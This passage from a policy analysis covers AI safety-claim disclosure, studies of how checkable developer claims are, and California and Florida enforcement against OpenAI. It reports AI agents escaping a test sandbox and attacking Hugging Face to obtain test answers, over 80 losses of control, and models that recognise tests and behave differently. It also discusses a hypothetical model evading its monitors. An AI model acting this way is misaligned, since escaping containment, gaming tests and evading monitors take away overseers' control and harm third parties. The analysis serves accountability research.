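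The ruling on AB 2013 is the only one about AI. Judge Jesus Bernal found that the law probably regulates commercial speech because it helps people choose between models, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He declined to use the lenient *Zauderer* test, however, and wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, though not a likelihood. On appeal, California calls the disclosures "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which exists to defend free speech, supports the state on this point. In Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, it argues that such laws help accurate information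 to flow. The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

The climate ruling is the best guide to how the court might treat safety claims. It allowed California to require factual reports on companies' own emissions, but not reports on climate risk. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court saw the risk reports as predictions and value-laden judgements on a politically contested subject, made within a framework the state had set. A model's refusal rate or the date of an incident resembles an emissions figure, while a statement that misalignment risk is "low" looks much more like a climate-risk report.

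A court could still distinguish SB 53 from the climate-risk law, because under SB 53 developers assess their own products using frameworks they wrote. The judges in the climate case were also divided, and a larger panel or the Supreme Court may review their decision.

If the distinction between facts and judgements survives, it will make a good American standard harder to write. The EU's code is valuable partly because it makes developers explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, and an American law that copied this would compel the kind of speech that courts protect most. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts. A law could do this by requiring developers to disclose test conditions, results and incident reports, while letting them decide whether to call the risk low.

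Another option is to require evidence only from developers that publish a safety claim. *Zauderer* concerned misleading advertising, so this rule would stay fairly close to that case. A developer could avoid the rule by making no claims, although its customers might then ask why. California would also need proof that misleading claims are a real problem. In the climate case, it argued that companies were misleading consumers, but the court found too little evidence of this in the record. METR's criticism of Anthropic's February report would be relevant, but one flawed report would not be enough to show a pattern.

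### No mandate, or a stricter one

Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer who worked on the brief supporting California, told Transformer that one could "plausibly say xAI doesn't want government disclosure requirements for AI, period". But Rashkovich is an opponent of xAI, and the company signed the safety chapter of the EU's code, though the AI Act would have bound it anyway. The arguments about speech and trade secrets suit a company that wants no mandate, because under them disclosure is an intrusion regardless of what it achieves.

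The argument that disclosure changes nothing appeals more to people who want stricter rules. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September and Stanford Law School's critique of SB 53 both use a version of it. Both would keep disclosure and add performance standards.

The climate ruling could support an argument for performance standards instead of disclosure. The court noted that California could have reduced emissions by regulating them directly, which would restrict speech less. A state could similarly forbid the release of any model that failed a specified safety test, without requiring the developer to publish anything. Companies that defeat disclosure laws in court may therefore face direct limits on their models, which most would probably like less. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology calls disclosure "the lightest touch mode of regulation available".

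Performance standards would also face the feasibility problem, since an agency would need the same test results to apply them. However, developers could submit those results privately when applying for approval.

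## Whether outsiders can check safety claims, and what developers would have to disclose

Disclosure rules and performance standards both depend on test results that outsiders can check. Researchers have gone through published documents one claim at a time to try to measure how often outsiders can do this.

### How many claims outsiders can check

Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from 16 public documents by 12 developers. It used a six-field rubric to judge whether an outsider could reproduce each claim from the information released with it. Only 21 per cent were directly verifiable. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete test descriptions and a lack of access to the test setting.

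The 21 per cent figure comes from a small sample, 13 of 61 claims. Even if the 61 were chosen at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 33 per cent. The rubric also excludes confidential evidence, so a claim could fail even if METR had seen the underlying material and confirmed it.

In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule used a larger sample of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs the same tests on many models. Mahule rated the support for each claim on a three-point scale aligned with the work of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

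| | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

The overall share of well-supported claims is between 33.5 and 42.8 per cent, allowing for the margin of error. The figure for safety claims is less certain because it is based on fewer claims. Anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face, and HELM's reports come from outside evaluators, so the results are better evidence about AI documentation in general than about frontier developers.

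Neither study can show how many claims are false, because a true claim can be poorly supported. The percentages also count a minor claim the same as one that justified a release. But both studies found that most claims were poorly supported, even though they used different documents and scales.

### What safety frameworks commit developers to

Safety frameworks contain promises about future models, and outsiders can check a promise only if it is specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The researchers worked for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs itself. Scores on each criterion ranged from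 0 to 100 per cent, and firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18 per cent. The scores are low partly because the benchmark is deliberately demanding, and few industries this young would do well on it. It is fairer to compare each company with what its competitors already promise. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

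The gap between typical and best practice was widest for governance, where the median score was 20 per cent and the best practices combined would score 75 per cent. For risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds, the best practices combined would score only 39 per cent. A law could therefore require much better governance disclosures now, but good rules for turning test results into judgements about risk may take longer to develop.

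The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. A company could also score well with thresholds too high to catch anything dangerous. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that the group scored.

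The frameworks' vagueness matters more than the ranking. Most companies used phrases like "as appropriate" when describing major steps such as pausing development, and they often did not make clear who would make the final decision. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better suited to improving a company's internal risk management than to helping outsiders hold it accountable. The vague wording also makes it hard to apply SB 53's penalties for breaking a framework.

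### When the results don't support the conclusion

Critics also complain that developers publish test results in system cards and then declare the model safe without explaining how the results support that conclusion. In spring 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model matched or beat human experts on most of its biology tests. It still placed o3 below its High threshold, and did not say what results would have put the model above it. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison.

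The conclusions about those models may have been right. The models are long out of date, but METR found a similar gap between evidence and conclusion in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026.

### What a developer would have to disclose

The failures in these documents suggest that a disclosure standard should first require developers to say exactly which version of the model they tested. It could be a checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training), the version intended for release, a copy with its refusals weakened so that testers could see what it was capable of, or the finished product with all its filters running. The scope statement that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose would specify which. A developer could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them, so that an auditor could check whether the tested version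 was the one on sale.

The test protocol should be detailed enough for a qualified person to repeat the test. For chemical and biological risks, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) provides 28 reporting criteria in six categories, with worked examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to judge existing reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses it to judge the reports for three frontier models. If an outside evaluator ran the test, the protocol should also state the level and type of access the evaluator had. *Audit Cards* (2025) treats the absence of this information as a shortcoming of current reports.

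A developer should also disclose how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities, a process researchers call elicitation. A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers gave it poor tools and a single attempt. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, and on one set the score rose from 5 to 100 per cent. A disclosure should state the number of attempts, the tools, the time allowed and whether testers retrained the model to perform better.

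Results need a margin of error, which depends heavily on how many times the developer ran the test. They should also cover every test the developer planned, including any it abandoned, because a developer that runs ten tests and publishes only the best three can mislead readers even if every number is accurate. Even complete results are limited, because models can now tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited by Vishwarupe and colleagues. Developers should therefore report any signs that a model recognised the test.

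The threshold for an acceptable result should be fixed before testing begins. Stelling and colleagues report that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyber capabilities. The final framework, published in August, contained no specific thresholds. The change may have had an innocent explanation, but xAI would have had to give one if it had been held to a dated threshold.

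All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they relied on words such as "severe". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, would require developers to express thresholds in terms of model behaviour or test results. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law is less precise. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the proposal covered the preemption of state law in much more detail than measurement methods or thresholds.

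The developer must then explain how it used the results to reach its decision. If a model scored higher than human experts on a biology test and the developer released it anyway, readers need to know whether the developer considered the test too easy or relied on safeguards to prevent misuse. The developer should also state what evidence would have changed its decision.

Developers should disclose internal dissent because a system card doesn't show whether a decision was unanimous or bitterly disputed. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026. One of them said, "I believe we were fired for prioritizing safety" (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). OpenAI says that they broke its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI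 risks*, 2026). A disclosure rule could not settle why they were fired, but it could reveal whether safety staff had objected to a particular release.

Requiring developers to disclose dissent could backfire if managers kept likely critics out of the review, or if staff feared seeing their objections in the press. The safest arrangement is probably for developers to publish how many reviewers disagreed and on what subject, and to give the original objections to an auditor who can also speak to the reviewers privately.

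Finally, a named person should be responsible for the claim. That person would have a personal reason to ask for the evidence before signing, and a regulator would know whom to question. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0 per cent, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Anthropic's 2025 proposal for a transparency law included a responsible corporate officer, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants far stricter regulation, also wants each developer to name one.

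### Rewriting a claim so that it can be false

Suppose that Harrow, the hypothetical developer, publishes this claim about a new model:

> We tested for loss of control and judged the risk low.

A regulator could prove this claim false only by showing that Harrow ran no tests or privately believed the risk was high. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. Readers can't answer any of these questions from Harrow's sentence. "Loss of control," for example, could mean anything from ignoring an instruction to escaping onto the internet.

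Harrow could improve the claim by naming a behaviour and giving a number:

> In 300 test runs, our model never evaded its monitoring without being caught.

A single missed evasion in the test records would disprove this version, but the claim is weaker evidence than it seems. If the model evades its monitoring in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no evasions in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Harrow also hasn't disclosed whether those runs gave the model any reason to misbehave, or what rate it would consider too high.

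A full version would read:

> In March we ran version 4.1 of our model, which is now on sale, 3,000 times on simulated office work, with the tools that customers get. Each task was easier to finish if the model evaded its monitoring, and six staff spent four weeks writing prompts to encourage this. We read every log and found 41 attempts, all of which the monitor caught. With 95 per cent confidence, it would miss an evasion in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such runs, the limit we had set on 10 January, before testing began. We call the risk low because the monitor runs on every customer's copy and stops the model when it detects an evasion. This conclusion would be wrong if the monitor were switched off, or if it missed evasions more often than our limit in ordinary use. Two of our nine reviewers opposed release because customers' tasks can last much longer than our tests. Karen Doyle, our chief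 risk officer, approved the release.

A regulator could now find the claim false in several ways:

| What Harrow states | What would prove it false |
|---|---|
| The tested version is the one on sale | The hash of the tested files does not match the product |
| It ran 3,000 tests | The records contain another 400 runs that Harrow left out |
| The monitor caught all 41 attempts | One log contains an evasion that the monitor missed |
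| It set the limit on 10 January | Internal records show a stricter limit until the results came in |
| The monitor runs on every copy | Some customers' copies run without it |
| Two of nine reviewers opposed release | The minutes record five objections |

Even one missed evasion would raise the upper limit on the rate to about 1.6 in 1,000, and Harrow would have failed its own test. An outsider with access to the model could also repeat the 3,000 runs. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, only about one such repetition in a thousand would produce ten or more missed evasions, so finding that many would be strong evidence against Harrow's claim.

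The fifth row of the table is realistic, given the long gap in the coverage of Anthropic's biological-weapons filters.

The rewritten claim could be true even if the model were too dangerous to sell. If customers ran the model a million times a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would allow up to 1,000 undetected evasions daily. A disclosure standard would not stop Harrow from choosing that limit, but it would let anyone see the number and object to it. The model might also have behaved well because it recognised the test, so Harrow should disclose any signs of this that it found in the logs.

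Most of the new text consists of facts about what Harrow did. A state could probably require Harrow to disclose those facts with less chance of violating the First Amendment than if it required Harrow to explain why it calls the risk low.

### Models used only inside the company

Outsiders can at least experiment with a model that is for sale, but they may not even know that a model exists if its developer uses it only internally. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes internal use as a blind spot in many earlier proposals for governing AI, and notes that an unreleased model was involved in the hacks by OpenAI's escaped agents.

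SB 53 requires summaries of the risks of internal use, and the EU's code requires a description of how a developer uses a model internally, but neither lists what these must contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., April 2026) proposes such a list. The list covers any model that does sensitive work inside a developer, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core systems, even if the public can use it too. A definition limited to unreleased models would miss a released model that was helping to train its successor.

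Their questions concern what the models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and how the company governs their use. They consider four disclosures the most valuable for the burden they impose:

- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors for, and how it plans to respond;
- how far the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models in areas such as cyberattack;
- which safeguards apply to the internal models;
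- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

The last of these is the closest to a number that a regulator could check. It matters because a misaligned model working on its successor could tamper with safety research or corrupt the training data. If people reviewed 90 per cent of changes last year and 20 per cent this year, the company is much less likely to notice such interference.

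Charnock and colleagues would require a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of internal models changed significantly. They prefer this to a section in the system card, because a developer may use a model internally for months without releasing anything. Deciding what counts as a significant change is difficult. One option they discuss is to require an update whenever a change undermines the developer's published argument that its internal use is safe, although this would still depend on the developer noticing the problem and admitting it.

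#### AI that develops AI

In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The system outlined in the group's August blueprint would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file confidential reports with the federal government every quarter and report any major change within four business days of discovering it. The timetable is based on the one for reports that American public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

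The blueprint gives three reasons for treating automated research separately. It could speed up progress in every dangerous area at once and make safety standards obsolete before officials could revise them. Human oversight also tends to shrink as automation grows. Finally, experts disagree about whether AI that improves AI will lead to runaway progress or stall, and the companies hold most of the evidence that could settle the question.

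Each report would give the share of computing power that the developer devotes to autonomous AI work in each of several categories. An auditor can check this against the company's records. Estimates of the researcher-hours the AI saved would only supplement this figure, because they are much easier to inflate or understate. Developers would also report how much of the AI's output a person examined and whether that review was meaningful. A review would not be meaningful if the supervisor received too much work to assess properly, lacked the information to judge it or could not intervene before the company used the result.

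These conditions address a weakness in the review figure that Charnock and colleagues want. A company could report that people reviewed every change even if staff approved hundreds a day without reading them. An auditor could look for this by checking how long reviewers spent on each change and planting a few faulty changes to see whether anyone stopped them.

The blueprint would penalise developers for knowingly false statements and for failing to keep records. It would protect those that corrected honest mistakes, and would not penalise any developer merely for making a truthful disclosure. Without that last protection, a developer with alarming figures would have a strong reason to hide them.

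Some companies already publish information of this kind. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reports that two leading developers separately disclosed in September 2026 that AI was increasingly building its own next version. But no law required them to use the same measures or to report again. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* concludes that regular, standardized disclosures are more useful for accountability than those made at a company's discretion. According to the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Governments would struggle to do this without comparable figures from each developer.

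Charnock and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to mislead in their reports, partly because SB 53 creates a written record that officials can later compare with the facts. This seems too optimistic, because the office that receives the reports cannot inspect the models, so a false report could go unnoticed unless an employee exposed it.

They acknowledge that reports alone are difficult to verify, and give two examples of what access can add. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Both exercises depended on the companies' consent.

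### What can be public and what needs an auditor

Vishwarupe and colleagues sort the evidence for safety claims into three tiers. Evidence is public by default. If publishing it would help criminals or expose private data, the developer shows it confidentially to independent experts and publishes a summary. If the developer can't show it even to those experts, it may still describe its work, but it may not use that evidence to claim that a model is below a threshold or safe to release. The tiers are meant for conference papers, but a law could apply the same rule to system cards.

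For the disclosures a safety claim needs, the division could look like this:

| Disclosure | Public | Auditor or authority only |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version name, hash, and whether it is the one on sale | Access to the model, to confirm the match |
| Test protocol | Purpose, conditions, tools and number of runs | Prompts and methods that would help an attacker |
| Elicitation effort | Staff time, number of attempts and general techniques | Attacks that worked |
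| Results | The outcome of every planned test, with its margin of error | Full logs |
| Threshold | The limit and the date the developer set it | Internal records that confirm the date |
| Reasoning | The argument, and what would make it fail | Details of security weaknesses |
| Dissent | How many reviewers disagreed, and about what | The original objections and the reviewers' names |
| Responsible person | Name and position | Evidence that the person saw before signing |
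| Internal use | General tasks, safeguards and the share of changes people review | Computing shares, research plans and the design of monitoring systems |

How developers divide their computing power should be disclosed only in confidence, and not just to protect trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues warn that if one company revealed a large shift of computing power towards internal research, its competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own. The American blueprint would likewise limit public summaries to information on safety, evaluation and oversight.

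Much of the public column requires little new work, because a developer that tests carefully already has the information. Publishing that information in a common format would make it far more useful. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a tool that combines scattered test results into standard records and marks which results are reproducible, well documented and comparable. The tool already covers 101,843 results from 5,816 models, so comparing disclosures at scale is technically feasible.

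Confidential disclosures are harder to put into practice. Anthropic released Mythos Preview with a technical report, a risk assessment and evaluations by two outside bodies, but Vishwarupe and colleagues note that important sections remained redacted and that outsiders could not reproduce the main safety findings. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* advises lawmakers not to require disclosures that nobody can verify unless they also create the means to do so. For safety claims, this means giving auditors enough access to find what a developer left out.

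## What the first attempts at enforcement show

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. In September, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating this requirement at least three times that year. The accusation is a useful test of the law because anyone can check it by comparing what OpenAI promised in its framework with what it published alongside its models.

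### The missing risk tiers

The document at issue is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to satisfy SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. It covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI grades risk from tier 1 to tier 3. A model at tier 3 for loss of control, for example, can outperform the best human experts on most complex projects and hide so well that monitoring cannot rule out an escape.

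OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards assigned a tier in any category, according to Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026). The Midas Project objects most strongly to the missing tier for loss of control, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment.

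OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks. The Midas Project answers that the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control. This is largely right. The older framework does track AI self-improvement, which OpenAI treats in the new one as a possible source of loss of control, but a model could evade its developer without improving itself.

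In its reply, OpenAI did not dispute that the tiers are missing from the system cards. No court has decided whether omitting them is illegal, and the answer depends on what OpenAI promised. The company wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", so it could argue that tiers were not practicable for these models. But it also wrote that, when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", which it could hardly do without assigning tiers first.

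OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. In that case it could have followed its framework and still broken another part of SB 53, which requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. OpenAI promised to publish "details of these assessments", which might not include the tiers. A court would have to decide whether a tier is a result that the company must summarize or a step in its internal reasoning.

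The accusation is weakest for harmful manipulation. OpenAI published tables of tiers only for the other three categories and described its approach to manipulation as exploratory. Manipulation is also outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so a California court might not enforce a promise about it. OpenAI published a table for loss of control, but called most of it exploratory too.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not explain how to count violations, so three releases with tiers missing in three categories could cost OpenAI up to $3 million or up to $9 million. Florida's Attorney General values the company at $850 billion, and even the larger penalty would be about 0.001% of that. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so The Midas Project cannot seek it.

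OpenAI's reply could create a further problem, because SB 53 also forbids large developers from making materially false statements about following their frameworks. If a court found that OpenAI had broken its framework, the company would have to show that its statement of confidence was reasonable and made in good faith. The framework's vague wording would probably help it show this.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

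The Midas Project was referring to an incident in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. California says there were about 700 agents and the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents attacked it to get the answers to the test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI says it did not know about the attack until Hugging Face told it days later.

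California said that the intrusion did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law defines an incident narrowly. Nobody was hurt and no one has reported catastrophic damage, so only deception by the models would have made the intrusion reportable.

It is debatable whether the models used deception in the legal sense. SB 53 exempts deception in tests designed to provoke it, but this test was about hacking, so the exemption might not have applied. However, a model can break through a barrier without deceiving anyone. The deception must also materially increase catastrophic risk, and the law does not say how large an increase is material. The state's answer is therefore the officials' interpretation, and a court might disagree.

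Hugging Face could itself have reported the attack, because SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. But a report from the public has to describe the same narrow kind of incident, and the Office of Emergency Services may choose not to review it. The office is required to review the reports that developers send.

Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but has since asked for a stronger law too. In a post on 21 August, it asked California to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or reaching confidential information. It also asked for stricter cybersecurity requirements throughout development, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI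 asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

Both requests go beyond disclosure, because they would impose rules on how developers work. Compulsory monitoring might have caught the escape before Hugging Face did. It would be expensive, since OpenAI's own new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). But as Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the requests, OpenAI did not ask California to widen the duty to report. A developer could detect the next break-in promptly and still not have to tell the state if nobody was injured. AB 1, the bill to rewrite SB 53, would close that gap.

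Other states have had to ask OpenAI for information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces a group of 15 states that contends the company tested its models without adequate safeguards or oversight.

### California's suit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's non-profit and for-profit arms. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws that have nothing specifically to do with AI, and does not cite SB 53:

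- the Unfair Competition Law, in section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices;
- section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets officials act against a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares.

SB 53 leaves room for such a suit, because it expressly preserves remedies under other laws.

Bonta says OpenAI made misleading claims to customers and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to stop them from breaking out and doing damage. He alleges that the company broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

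These are still allegations, which the state makes "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for facts that a plaintiff believes but has not yet proved. The two sides agree on some of what happened, though, and OpenAI acknowledged the escape in a report of 26 August, long before the suit.

| | OpenAI's account | California's allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Models under test bypassed controls that isolated them from the internet | OpenAI knew that the models were dangerous and that the test environment was flawed |
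| Detection | It learned of the attack from Hugging Face | It had ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks |
| Other incidents | Every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem | OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly |
| Cooperation | It has engaged constructively with the Attorney General | It sent mostly public material and redacted documents |

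In a statement quoted in Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), OpenAI also says that since July it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It says the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for an industry-wide challenge. These points may influence what a court orders, but they do not establish that OpenAI's earlier statements were true. If every laboratory has the problem, OpenAI may also find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the attack.

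The gap between 80 incidents and 27 does not prove deception. The two figures may count different things, and SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report most of these incidents if nobody was hurt. The gap is clearer evidence of what the public would miss without an investigation. Bonta learned the larger number by questioning the company, and complains that he still lacks details of most cases. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. A standard with a broader definition of an incident would have produced this information routinely, without a subpoena.

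#### Why the state might prefer an older law

The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant, far less than SB 53's $1 million. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them. The total could be much higher if the court counted each misled customer as a violation. California also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly and give up any resulting profits.

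The more important remedy is probably a court order. Bonta is asking a judge to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public, which could change how the company tests its models. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines.

The older Unfair Competition Law also covers more kinds of statement. California would generally need to show only that a statement about testing was likely to deceive the public. Under SB 53, it would have to show that the statement was false and concerned either catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly, or the company's compliance with its framework.

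A claim under SB 53 would still be possible. In the security section of its framework, OpenAI wrote, "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default," meaning that models run in closed environments with limited outgoing connections. The escape casts doubt on that sentence, but the words "by default" allow exceptions. OpenAI also wrote that its processes for assessing and reducing risk apply to internal models only "in some cases". Bonta would have to overcome both qualifications, as well as the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

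### Florida's suit

Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. His suit is about harm to ChatGPT users, particularly children. He alleges that the product has encouraged suicide, helped people plan violence and caused addiction. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. It contains ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026).

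Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that ChatGPT was safe and adequately tested, while undermining safety for profit. These allegations are also unproven. According to ConsumerAffairs (2026), OpenAI responded that it had put safety measures in place. Florida is also conducting a criminal investigation, separate from the lawsuit.

| | SB 53 | California's Unfair Competition Law | Florida's deceptive practices law |
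|---|---|---|---|
| Accusation against OpenAI | It left out the risk tiers described in its framework | It misled the public about how it tested models | It misled consumers about the safety of ChatGPT |
| Who makes it | The Midas Project, which cannot sue | The Attorney General | The Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | $10,000 per wilful violation |

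Under Florida's law, a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to their detriment. These tests suit Florida's case because the alleged victims used the product OpenAI was promoting. California's case fits consumer law less neatly because the agents attacked organisations that may never have relied on anything OpenAI said about its testing. The nuisance claim helps because the state does not have to show that the victims were misled.

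California has an advantage over Florida because it relies on more specific statements. Logs and internal messages can show whether anyone was monitoring the models in July. Florida relies partly on OpenAI's claim that safety is "core to our mission", and courts often treat such broad self-praise as opinion that nobody can prove false.

Both suits are also poor substitutes for a disclosure standard, because a state can punish a misleading statement only if the developer made one. Bonta would have had a much weaker case against a company that said nothing about its test environments, so aggressive use of deception law could lead developers to publish less. The Federal Trade Commission's power over deceptive practices has the same drawback. A compulsory standard prevents companies from protecting themselves by staying silent.

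### Thresholds that developers reinterpret or drop

A developer can also avoid breaking a promise by deciding that it does not apply. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several such disputes from 2025 and early 2026. The article presents the Midas Project's findings, so it is a critic's account, but its scores and dates would be easy to refute if wrong.

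| Developer | What it had promised | What it did | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Not to deploy a model that lies more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty | Released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent | The threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding |
| OpenAI | To add safeguards against misalignment once a model reached High for cybersecurity | Released GPT-5.3-Codex at that level with measures that, it conceded, might not appear to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods |
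| Google | To run new evaluations after a material increase in performance | Updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1, and cited the older model's evaluations | Deep Think ran on the older model, and additional tests had confirmed that it was safe |

xAI's case is the simplest because the threshold was a number. Its framework of August 2025 had dropped the draft's thresholds for dangerous capabilities but did include this one for honesty. The company released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later. Gallagher argues that coding models arguably pose a greater risk of loss of control than chatbots, because they act with less supervision. Whoever is right about that, xAI would have been more convincing if it had written the exception into the framework before it needed one.

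xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit. A result that close means little without a margin of error. On a test of 1,000 questions, for example, chance alone could move the score by about 3 percentage points in either direction.

SB 53 was not yet in force when xAI released the coding model. If the same thing happened today, a court could compare the score with the threshold and decide whether the framework allowed an exception. The OpenAI dispute would be harder to settle, because the company said it had no robust way to measure the long-range autonomy on which its interpretation depended. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. The Google case depends on which model Deep Think was running on. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led the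 Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along. An auditor with access to Google's systems could have checked this in a day.

#### Anthropic's two documents

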